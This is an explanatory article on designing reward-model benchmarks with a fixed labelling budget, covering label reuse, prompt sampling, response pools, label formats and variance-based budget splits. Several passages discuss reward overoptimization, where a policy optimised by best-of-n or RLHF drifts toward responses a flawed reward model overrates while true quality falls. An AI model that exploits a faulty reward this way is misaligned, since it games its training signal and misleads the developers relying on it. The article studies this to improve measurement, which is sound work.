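# Building reward-model benchmarks under a fixed labelling budget

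## What a reward-model benchmark measures and why its labels can be reused

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how strongly people would prefer that response, or whether it is correct. The responses usually come from a language model, and developers use the scores to choose among them or to train that language model. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts and responses, with labels that record judgments of the responses' quality. To test a reward model, one runs it on the collection and counts how often its scores agree with the labels. The labels are the expensive part because people or large models must supply them. The labelling budget is the number of labels a builder can afford, or their total price.

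Developers use benchmark accuracy to compare reward models, choose between them and decide how far to trust them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this practice for models that score answers about images.

### How a reward model learns its scores

Most reward models begin as language models. In the standard recipe, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out, developers replace the layers that predict the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the result on preference data: prompts with two responses each, one of which a labeller chose and the other of which the labeller rejected. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

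P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

and training adjusts the model until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair this means making log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt changes no probabilities. This means a score of 0.8 on one prompt cannot be compared with a score of 0.8 on another. Within one prompt, a lead of one point on the scale above corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Benchmarks therefore compare scores within a prompt.

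*Sailing by the Stars*, a survey by Wu (2025), covers both reward models that output only a number and generative reward models, which write a critique or a verdict in words. The difference hardly matters for most benchmarks, as long as the model can pick the better of the stored responses to a prompt.

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring responses. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) tested both methods on a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, and they preferred an answer from the model after reinforcement learning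 to one from the original model 58% of the time. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged but requires n responses to every question, while reinforcement learning does its extra computation during training. Because both methods favour high scores, both will favour responses that a faulty reward model overrates.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a builder takes the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" and has a language model, called the reference policy, write four responses, called the response pool. An oracle rates each response from 1 to 10. The oracle is the source of the labels that the builder treats as true. It can be people, an automatic check, or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. Two candidates, the reward models under evaluation, then score the same four responses.

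| Response | Oracle's rating | Candidate P | Candidate Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 9 | 1.8 | 14 |
| B: correct but rambling | 7 | 2.1 | 5 |
| C: half right | 4 | 0.3 | 8 |
| D: wrong | 2 | −0.9 | 6 |

Four ratings yield six comparisons. Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which a model scores the preferred response higher. P wrongly scores B above A but gets the other five comparisons right, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Q wrongly ranks B below both C and D, so its accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Q's scores are larger than P's, but this doesn't affect its accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores.

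For best-of-4, however, Q is the better choice here because it picks A, which the oracle rated 9, while P picks B, rated 7. Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but only mistakes at the top of the ranking affect selection. The same four ratings can be used to compute either score, as well as RETA, which averages the oracle's ratings over the top-ranked fraction of the pool.

### Why the labels stay usable

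Suppose a third candidate, R, appears a year later. It scores the same four responses, and the builder repeats the arithmetic without new labels from the oracle. A reward model scores responses but doesn't write them, so testing a new one adds no text to label. The rating of 9 depends only on the prompt and response A, not on which reward models are being tested. If the oracle compares responses instead of rating them, each label likewise depends only on the prompt and the two responses.

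A chatbot does bring new text. MT-Bench has language models judge chatbots' replies in conversations of several turns, and Chatbot Arena collects the public's votes between two outputs; a new chatbot writes new replies, and the earlier verdicts do not cover them. When Nakano and colleagues reported that people preferred their best system's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, those labels described one system's answers. A successor would have had to go back to the labellers. (Questions whose answers a program can check are an exception, since grading new text then costs almost nothing.)

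A builder who collects N responses to each of k prompts pays for k × N labels once and can reuse them for later reward models at no extra labelling cost. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 256 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 100 prompts. GPT-4 rated all 25,600 responses for $199.30 in total, with each rating being the mean of ten samples. The paper gives results for ten reward models, so the labels cost about $20 per model. An eleventh would lower the average to about $18, though computing would still be needed to score all 25,600 responses with it.

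Labels can't always be reused, though, because each records one oracle's view under one set of instructions. A builder who rated responses for helpfulness and now cares about harmlessness needs new labels. The form of the label also limits which reward models can be tested. Chen and colleagues needed a separate score for every response, so they left out PairRM, which compares two responses. Lambert and colleagues could include it because their benchmark only requires a model to pick the better of two responses.

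### Labelling once or labelling again

The alternative is to collect fresh labels for each candidate reward model. In the cheapest version, the candidate selects from newly drawn responses and the oracle judges only those selections. In the most thorough version, a language model is trained against the candidate and the oracle judges what the trained model writes. An intermediate option is to label only where candidates disagree.

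Fresh labels can cover text that no stored pool contains, which matters most for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n always returns something that the reference policy wrote, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy. The size of that change can be measured with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) at n = 64. Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning of their largest model at about 12 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods optimise. Taken only as a distance from the starting point, the 12-nat figure suggests that a trained policy may favour responses that would hardly ever appear in a few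 hundred draws from the original model. The builder cannot use stored labels to check how a candidate reward model scores those responses.

Besides saving money, stored labels make results easier to compare. Every candidate faces the same prompts, responses and verdicts, so a difference between two results cannot come from a more generous labeller or easier questions. Tests that go through a trained policy lose much of this comparability. Chen and colleagues object to them because the builder must first tune and complete a training run for each candidate, because a single run may not represent what the candidate would do with another language model, and because training usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, which can hide the faults of a bad reward model. The last problem seems to me to have no easy fix, since removing the penalty would test the candidate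 under conditions that few developers use.

### From held-out comparisons to public benchmarks

Developers first used stored labels to evaluate reward models by setting aside part of their preference data and reporting accuracy on it. Nakano and colleagues, for example, kept about 5,500 of their 21,500 human comparisons for evaluation alone. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy tops out at between 60% and 70% on two of the best-known held-out sets, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies and OpenAI's on summaries, because the labellers disagreed with one another.

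WebGPT also contains an early form of evaluation from a scored pool. To predict how good the best of n answers would be, Nakano and colleagues drew one large set of answers to each question, scored each answer, and calculated the expected result for every n from that set, instead of drawing new answers for each estimate and each n. The scores used as ground truth came from a second reward model, trained on separate data, rather than from people. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the team expected them to become too favourable beyond some larger n. People judged the headline comparisons of the final systems.

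Gao and colleagues took the substitution further because human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the oracle, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and on these they trained candidates of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised against each candidate, using the WebGPT estimator for best-of-n, and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n the curve followed

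R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

with α and β depending on the size of the candidate and of its training data. The experiment made it possible to see a candidate go wrong under pressure without paying a single labeller, at the price of an oracle that is itself only a model of human preference. Researchers still work this way: Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a gold model of 70 billion parameters label the data for candidates of 0.6 to 4 billion.

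Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024) gave outsiders a common test for reward models. Ai2 announced it in March 2024 as the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models used in RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a larger rival a few months later, also treats it as the first. It was the first general public benchmark, but Lambert and colleagues, who built it, cite a narrower one from 2023 that tested reward models on contrasting instructions. RewardBench's four main sections hold 2,985 pairs of responses: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right when it scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so random guessing gets half right on average.

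Much of RewardBench came from material where the better answer was already known. Its code section pairs correct programs with buggy versions, and its mathematics section pairs reference answers with wrong ones. The builders wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, which avoids some of the disagreement that limited older test sets. Ai2 scored over 30 reward models for the launch and invited developers to submit more; the paper reports over 80. Top models later approached the maximum score, but researchers still use the labels. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses them as one of its two tests of pairwise quality, and *RM-OPD* (2026) includes them among eight public suites that together supplied 35,184 test samples for a new training method. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) drew on five existing label sets, one of them with 16,038 human preference pairs, which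 is more labelling than most teams could have commissioned for a single paper.

The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing succeeds only a quarter of the time. The team scored over 100 reward models on it. By then, specialised benchmarks had appeared alongside the general ones. Malik and colleagues list some that test a single attribute, such as robustness to typing errors or performance across languages, and others for images or for separate steps of reasoning.

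In 2026 the specialised sets moved towards longer and costlier material. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) collects preferences over whole sequences of actions by tool-using agents. For agents that operate a computer, *OSReward* (2026) supplies verdicts from several stages of human annotation, and *SeekJudge* (2026) offers 278 tasks with a human label on each sequence and every step. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks from about 30 language models. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 comparisons built from research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Strict filters on length and difficulty kept that set small.

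Because the labels can be reused, one reward model can be scored on several of these sets, and its results show how much a score depends on the pool used to build the set. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1%, the highest of the reward models that Malik and colleagues tested. It scored 70.9% on the legal pairs and 68.1% on the pairs of research reports, even though guessing there would give 50%. The weights were the same each time, but the prompts, the reference policies and the oracle changed, and a benchmark score measures agreement with that particular combination.

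## Choosing the prompts and responses to label

Before buying any labels, a benchmark's builder chooses the prompts, then the language models that answer them, then the kind of verdict the oracle gives on the answers. All three choices affect the benchmark's results.

### Prompts from users and from older tests

The simplest method is to sample prompts uniformly at random from a large collection that resembles the intended use. A reward model's average performance on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its average over the collection. The choice of collection matters at least as much as the sampling, because random sampling can't correct for a collection that differs from the intended use.

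*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that uses random draws in both of its halves. For the first half, its builders drew 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, weighting the draw so that 20 chosen language models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, then drew the final 16,038 pairs. The votes come from 6,120 people, and a little over half of the prompts are in English. Because the flagged conversations were removed, this half provides little evidence about how a reward model treats dangerous requests.

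Frick, Li and colleagues report in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* that the other half has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, or 81,760 in total. The prompts come from five existing tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered up to 500 randomly chosen prompts from each test, 32 times per prompt. The researchers then discarded most prompts that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. If all 32 responses are wrong, a reward model has no correct one to pick, and a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess. The researchers drew about 128 of the remaining prompts for each model and test.

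This filter keeps the prompts whose labels can separate reward models. But those prompts are of middling difficulty for the model that answered them, so a score on them no longer estimates performance on the original tests. The builder also needs the labels before deciding which prompts to keep. This matters little when a program checks the answers, but with human labellers the builder would pay for labels on prompts that are then discarded.

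Malik and colleagues wanted prompts for RewardBench 2 that had not been used in any earlier test. If a reward-model benchmark takes its prompts from the tests that developers later run on their trained language models, the two sets of results may agree merely because the tests share questions. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased queries from WildChat, which collects chatbot conversations with users' consent. The team used automatic classifiers to rate quality and identify topics, inspected prompts by hand, and checked for overlap with twenty widely used tests. This left around 3,000 prompts, which further manual checks reduced to 1,865.

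The prompts fall into six domains, ranging from 495 prompts on staying on topic ("Focus") and 475 on factual accuracy down to 160 on following precise instructions and 102 on questions with several right answers. The overall score averages the six domains equally, so one precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. The score therefore reflects the builders' view of which skills matter and is not an average over what users ask.

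*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two kinds of source separate. Its Chinese-language benchmark, CheemsBench, has 1,146 prompts from eight open datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. Most of the leading reward models did worse on the users' instructions. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, for instance, ordered 75.0% of comparisons correctly on the open datasets and 72.2% on the instructions. The gap is small, but a builder who uses only recycled prompts can't measure it.

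### Drawing prompts that differ from one another

If half the prompts in a collection ask for recipes, about half the labels in a random sample will go to recipes, and the builder may learn little from the fiftieth. Chen and colleagues therefore chose their 100 prompts with a k-determinantal point process (k-DPP), a random draw of k items that favours sets whose members differ from one another. They drew from a test set of 2,345 items from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. The procedure has three steps.

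1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar content point in similar directions. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.
2. The builder forms a similarity matrix L = λEᵀE, where the columns of E are the vectors and λ is a scaling constant. Each entry of L measures how similar two prompts are.
3. An algorithm draws a set S of k prompts with probability proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of the part of L that belongs to those prompts. The determinant is large when the vectors point in different directions and zero when two of them coincide.

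There are too many sets of 100 prompts out of 2,345 to compute the determinant for each one. One practical method starts from any set of k prompts and repeatedly tries swapping one of them for a prompt outside the set, favouring swaps that raise the determinant. After enough swaps, the result is close to a true draw.

For example, suppose a collection has three recipe requests, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and one tax question, with a similarity of 0.1 to each recipe request. The builder wants two prompts. With vectors of length one and λ = 1, the determinant for a pair is 1 minus the squared similarity, which is 0.19 for two recipe requests and 0.99 for a recipe request and the tax question. There are three pairs of each kind, so the tax question appears in (3 × 0.99)/(3 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.19), or 84%, of the draws, and each recipe request appears in 39%. Under simple random sampling,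 every prompt would have a 50% chance of being chosen.

The rare prompt is therefore overrepresented, which can distort the score. If a reward model orders responses correctly 90% of the time on recipes and 50% of the time on tax, its average over the collection is 80%, but its plain average over k-DPP samples is 73%. To correct this, the builder can weight each selected prompt's result by one divided by the prompt's chance of selection, then divide the weighted sum by the total weight. In the example, this brings the expected score to 79%, and the small remaining bias generally shrinks in larger samples. The builder can estimate the selection chances without labels by repeating the draw many times.

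A rougher correction assigns every prompt in the collection to the selected prompt it most resembles, then weights each selected prompt by the number assigned to it. If the sample contains one recipe and the tax question, the weights are 3 and 1 and the result is exactly 80%.

Weighting is only necessary if the score is meant to describe the collection. A builder looking for failures on unusual requests may want the extra rare prompts and report the results on them separately.

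Chen and colleagues call their sample both diverse and representative, yet they give all 100 prompts equal weight. They divide each prompt's result by the mean rating of its responses, which adjusts for difficulty but does not change the mix of prompts. They do not compare the k-DPP with a random draw, so their paper offers no evidence that the method made the benchmark more accurate. By their cost formula, embedding the whole collection cost about 0.1% as much as the labels.

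### How far a random draw can be trusted

The best evidence on random selection comes from a related problem, shrinking an existing benchmark without changing models' scores. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 that use text, scores from a random fifth of the items differed from the full-benchmark scores by 2.1 percentage points on average, and scores from a random twentieth differed by 4.6. Most draws had small errors, but a few had much larger ones.

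The large errors arise because language models tend to fail on the same items. A draw with too many easy items raises every model's score at once. If σ is the spread of a model's item scores, ρ the average correlation between models and M the number of models, the typical size of this shared shift is

s = c(k) σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where c(k) shrinks as the number of selected items, k, grows. Adding models reduces only the second term under the root, so some of the error remains however many models take the test. Reward models often share base models and training data, and their errors probably correlate in the same way.

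Ling and colleagues propose a remedy called BestRand. It draws a random pool of items four times as large as the final subset and runs five "probe" models on the pool. It then draws 128 candidate subsets and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages over the pool. On the text benchmarks, this cut the error from 2.1 to 1.7 points for subsets containing one fifth of the items. It barely improved the ranking of the models, whose mean rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.922, against 0.921 for random subsets. A builder who only wants to know which reward model is better therefore has little to gain from BestRand.

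BestRand is also hard to use for a new reward-model benchmark. It requires measuring how well the probes do on every item in the pool, which for reward models takes the oracle's labels, so the builder would have to label four times as many prompts as end up in the benchmark. The method suits shrinking a set that is already labelled, or cases where automatic checks make labels nearly free.

Ling and colleagues also tested four methods that select items from the text of the prompts alone, and these often did considerably worse than random selection. Two have a similar aim to the k-DPP. One avoids choosing near-duplicates, and the other repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from the last one chosen. All four methods used unweighted averages of the selected items, so part of their error may come from overrepresenting rare prompts. Weighting the items doesn't guarantee a lower error, however. Anchor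 Points, which groups items by models' past answers and weights each selected item by the size of its group, had nearly twice the average error of random selection on text. The study included neither a k-DPP nor a reward-model benchmark (the nearest was JudgeBench, 350 items for testing model judges), so it is only indirect evidence against diversity sampling.

On this evidence, a sensible default is to sort the prompts by type of use and draw at random within each type. The builder can oversample rare types, as long as the final average weights each type by its true share. This gives much of the coverage that a k-DPP aims for, and each prompt's chance of selection is known in advance.

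### Who writes the responses

A benchmark can only reveal a reward model's faults on the kinds of text in its pool. If every response is poor, the benchmark tests distinctions that no user will care about, and if the responses are nearly alike, the oracle's verdicts will mostly be noise. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a reference policy that writes competent and varied responses. They rejected the base version of Llama 2 7B because it had trouble writing good responses, and used the chat version at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the responses are).

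Their results show how narrow such a pool can be. Using GPT-4's own ratings to select the best quarter of the responses to each prompt raised the mean rating by only 18% over the average response. The ten reward models achieved gains between 3% and 6%, a spread of about three percentage points. A pool from several models of different strength would probably widen the range, though some of the added distinctions would be easy. Chen and colleagues left mixed reference policies to future work.

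Newer benchmarks collect responses from several models. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 language models and some written by people. CheemsBench draws its five responses per prompt from a group of twelve models, ranging from one with 1.8 billion parameters to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the open models produced garbled Chinese. Wen and colleagues had annotators discard responses with long meaningless stretches but keep those that only occasionally switched into another language, since such text will also appear in the responses a reward model scores in use.

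When responses to the same prompt come from different models, a reward model that favours the style of strong models can pick many winners without judging the content. This shortcut doesn't help in best-of-n or at each step of reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to separate responses from a single language model. PPE's automatically checked half avoids the problem by taking all 32 responses in a set from the same model and varying the model between sets. The task is hard. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from these sets, and the best averaged 69%, against 50% for guessing. PPE's arrangement seems the best available for a general benchmark, and it needs no more labels than a single reference policy would.

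Builders can also manufacture bad responses, which guarantees that every prompt has a right and a wrong answer. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues told some models to slip subtle factual errors into their answers. For the Focus domain, they had a language model rewrite the prompt slightly, so that the resulting answers missed the original request. The PPE team objects to such methods because forced errors may look different from the ones models make unprompted. RewardBench 2 scores weakly support this objection. The leading reward model scored 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on precise instructions, where the wrong responses were natural failures. The two domains differ in many other ways, so artificial errors may not explain the gap.

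If the benchmark has an intended use, that use should determine where the responses come from. When a reward model will be used to train a particular language model, Chen and colleagues suggest using the language model from before that training as the reference policy. If the benchmark is meant to predict best-of-n results, the pool should consist of independent samples from the model that best-of-n will use. A set built to contain one good response and three bad ones can't show how often that model would produce a good one.

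### What the oracle records

The form of the label decides how many comparisons each prompt yields and which scores the builder can calculate later.

A pair of responses gives one comparison, or none if the labeller calls a tie. PPE's human-preference half uses pairs and leaves ties out of its accuracy measure. The pairs cover a great many prompts, but each pair doesn't show how the preferred response would compare with a third.

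One good response among four gives three comparisons out of a possible six, since the bad responses have no order among themselves. Malik and colleagues established which response was good in a different way for each domain:

- For factual accuracy, two language models judged each response separately, and the team kept only verdicts on which both agreed.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked compliance.
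- For mathematics, the team took a majority vote over answers and then verified every item by hand.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every example.
- For Focus, the team verified the method of producing off-topic answers but not each item.

Unlike the other domains, the sixth, Ties, uses prompts with several equally good answers. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers, and a reward model should score all of them above any wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This tests whether the model arbitrarily prefers some equally good answers to others, which an ordinary pair can't detect.

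Rankings yield more comparisons from each prompt. CheemsBench arranges the five responses to a prompt in a circle and has annotators rank each set of three neighbours, which gives five tasks: 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2. The tasks compare adjacent responses twice and the other pairs once, so the 15 comparisons cover all 10 pairs. Different annotators do the tasks independently, so their judgements can conflict. For example, one may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

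Wen and colleagues resolve such conflicts with a graph in which each response is a point and each preference is an arrow. An algorithm searches for cycles, merges the responses in each cycle into one tied group, and repeats this until no cycles remain. It then orders the groups into a partial ranking. For example, the ranking 1 above {2, 3} above {4, 5} supplies 8 of the 10 possible comparisons. Across the benchmark, 17,600 of a possible 24,920 comparisons remained, or about 7 per prompt.

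Merging is cautious, but it can discard correct labels. If annotators correctly judge that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, one mistaken verdict that D beats A puts all four in a tie and erases all six comparisons between them. A builder who uses this method should keep the original verdicts so that a later analysis can treat conflicts differently.

If the oracle judges each response separately, the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of labels. N ratings imply N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, minus ties. Right-or-wrong verdicts produce many ties. A set of 32 responses with c correct ones yields c(32 − c) comparisons, so 16 correct responses give 256 of the 496 possible. The 256 ratings that Chen and colleagues collected for each prompt imply up to 32,640 comparisons, or more than 3 million over the whole benchmark. If the ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 10, nearly a tenth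 of these comparisons would have to be ties. Chen and colleagues averaged ten ratings per response, which leaves fewer exact ties but many differences too small to trust.

| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | Form of label | Comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 2 | preferred response or tie | 1 or 0 |
| RewardBench 2, except Ties | 4 | one good, three bad | 3 |
| CheemsBench | 5 | partial ranking | up to 10, about 7 on average |
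| PPE, checked answers | 32 | right or wrong | up to 256 |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 | rating from 1 to 10 | up to 32,640 |

The last column overstates the advantage of ratings, because comparisons that share a response are not independent. If the oracle badly overrates one response out of 256, that one error may make as many as 255 comparisons wrong. The 3 million comparisons also cover only 100 prompts. How to split the budget between prompts and responses is a separate question.

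Unlike rankings, ratings record how much better one response is than another. A ranking can show that a reward model chose the second-best response, but not how much worse that response was. RETA needs ratings rather than rankings. A builder can convert ratings into rankings or pairs but can't recover ratings from pairs. Ratings are therefore the better choice when the oracle can apply one scale consistently across a prompt's responses. When it can't, as may happen with many annotators who each see only a few responses, direct comparisons are safer.

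## Dividing the budget among prompts, responses and repeat ratings

The number of ratings that a builder pays for is

B = k × N × R

for k prompts with N responses each, if the oracle rates every response R times. A budget of 25,600 ratings could cover 100 prompts in depth or 6,400 thinly. More prompts make a comparison between two candidates more precise, while more responses per prompt let the benchmark test stronger selection, such as best-of-64 instead of best-of-4. Researchers disagree about whether repeat ratings are worth buying, mostly because they use different scores and different kinds of rater.

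### Where the error in a comparison comes from

Suppose a builder wants to know whether candidate P selects better responses than candidate Q. For each prompt, the builder averages the oracle's ratings of the quarter of responses that P scores highest, does the same for Q, and subtracts. The estimate is the mean of these differences over all k prompts. Statisticians call it a paired difference because P and Q are compared on the same prompts.

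Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing because two models usually score low on the same questions, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes this shared variation. In his example, each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5. He says pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half (1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12 with pairing, against 1/6 without). With this correction, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take about 727 questions, not the 969 he reports.

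The difference that the builder observes on prompt q has four parts:

d_q = δ + u_q + w_q + e_q

- δ is the average difference over all the prompts that the benchmark represents.
- u_q is the gap between δ and the true difference on this prompt. It would remain even with endless responses and perfect ratings.
- w_q is the error from seeing only N of the responses that the reference policy could have written.
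- e_q is the noise in the oracle's ratings.

If the last three parts are independent, their variances add. Averaging over N responses divides the variance of w_q by N, and averaging over N responses with R ratings each divides the variance of e_q by NR. Averaging over prompts then divides everything by k:

Var(mean difference) = σ_u²/k + σ_w²/(kN) + σ_e²/(kNR)

Only more prompts can reduce the between-prompt part, σ_u²/k. The within-prompt part, σ_w²/(kN), depends on the total number of responses, and the rating noise depends on the total number of ratings, B. With B fixed, rating each response twice leaves the rating noise unchanged and means using fewer prompts or responses. If every rating costs the same, the variance under this formula is lowest with one rating per response and as few responses per prompt as the score allows.

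Miller splits the variance similarly, but he treats the noise in the two models' scores as separate because each model writes its own answers. Two reward models share the same responses and ratings, so much of the noise cancels, and any response that both candidates select drops out of the difference between their scores. If each candidate selects a fraction η of the pool, a share f of each selection is missing from the other, and single ratings have a standard deviation of σ, then σ_e² = 2fσ²/η. With η = 1/4, f = 1/2 and σ = 1, this gives 4. σ_e² is much smaller when the two candidates select nearly the same responses.

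Dividing by N works for scores that average over a fixed fraction of the pool, and works approximately for ranking accuracy. It fails for a score that depends only on the top response, because that score uses just one rating however large the pool is.

### Spending 25,600 labels in three ways

Suppose, for illustration, that the between-prompt standard deviation is 0.5 points on a ten-point scale and the within-prompt standard deviation, including rating noise, is 4/√N. With one rating per response, the standard error of the mean difference is √((0.25 + 16/N)/k). The last column of the table gives the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

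| Prompts × responses | Between-prompt variance | Within-prompt variance | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 256 | 0.00250 | 0.000625 | 0.056 | 0.16 |
| 800 × 32 | 0.00031 | 0.000625 | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| 6,400 × 4 | 0.00004 | 0.000625 | 0.026 | 0.07 |

The within-prompt variance is 16/25,600 in every row. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 800 nearly halves the standard error, because differences between prompts cause four fifths of the variance in the first row. Going from 800 to 6,400 cuts it by only another 16%. With pools of 256, a builder would need about 333 prompts, or 85,000 labels, to match the precision of the 800 × 32 design.

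Other assumptions change the size of the gaps between the designs but not their ranking. With a between-prompt standard deviation of 0.1, the three standard errors are 0.027, 0.025 and 0.025, so deep pools reduce precision very little. With a standard deviation of 1, they are 0.103, 0.043 and 0.028.

Chen and colleagues chose the same 100 × 256 dimensions for RETA. Anyone analysing such a benchmark should compute the standard error from the 100 prompt-level differences. Treating all 25,600 labels as independent would give 0.025 in this example, less than half the true figure. Miller found a larger distortion in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

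Equal prices are another assumption. A new prompt can cost more than a new response if someone has to find it, check it and write a reference answer. If c_p is the cost of adding a prompt and c_y the cost of adding a response with its rating, the most precise design for the money has

N = (4/0.5) × √(c_p/c_y)

under the same assumptions. If a prompt costs as much as ten responses, N is about 25. Where prompts are nearly free, the formula pushes N down to the smallest pool that can still answer the builder's question.

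### What deeper pools can test

A pool of four responses is too small to estimate what happens when a candidate picks the best of 32. The WebGPT estimator averages over subsets of n responses from a pool of N, so it works for any n up to N. Drawing more than N with replacement only repeats responses that the oracle has already rated. Even n = N is a poor choice, because there is only one subset of that size and each prompt's result depends on a single response. Chen and colleagues occasionally saw their estimates become unstable when they drew more than 250 of their 256 responses. For n of about ten or more, an estimate carries roughly as much information as 2N/n − 1 independently selected responses per prompt, or about seven when the pool is four times as large as n.

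The KL divergence measures how strong the selection is, and the usual formula for best-of-n can be derived from ranks. Rank all the responses that the reference policy could write by the candidate's score, and let u be the share that a given response beats. For a random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore

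KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 2.5 for n = 32 and 4.5 for n = 256. The selected response is on average at the 80th, 97th and 99.6th percentiles of the candidate's own ranking, respectively.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that the same response never comes up twice. In a counterexample by Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, so the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

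They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)p, where p is the probability of the most likely response. The formula is nearly exact for answers of several paragraphs, where p is usually tiny, but it can be far off for short answers. If a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow and picks each of the seven with equal probability, the divergence stays below log 7, or about 1.9 nats, for every n. A pool of 256 responses to that prompt would be mostly duplicates.

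Deeper pools matter because a candidate can look sound under weak selection and fail under strong selection. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2022 with curves that rose and then fell. In their experiments, larger language models reached the peak at about the same divergence as smaller ones, which suggests that a stronger reference policy doesn't by itself call for a deeper pool. Under the newer law of Aouad and colleagues, performance grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, until the divergence reaches a limit set by the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Below that limit, best-of-256 would gain about 35% more than best-of-32 but need eight times as many responses. The law leaves out constant factors, so a builder can't use it to calculate exactly where the limit lies.

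There is also evidence that collecting more responses per prompt makes a benchmark more useful at the same cost. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the oracle for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the candidate's accuracy and the quality lost by optimising a language model against the candidate instead of the oracle. Accuracy predicted this loss better on test sets with more responses per prompt, both at an equal sample size and at an equal annotation budget.

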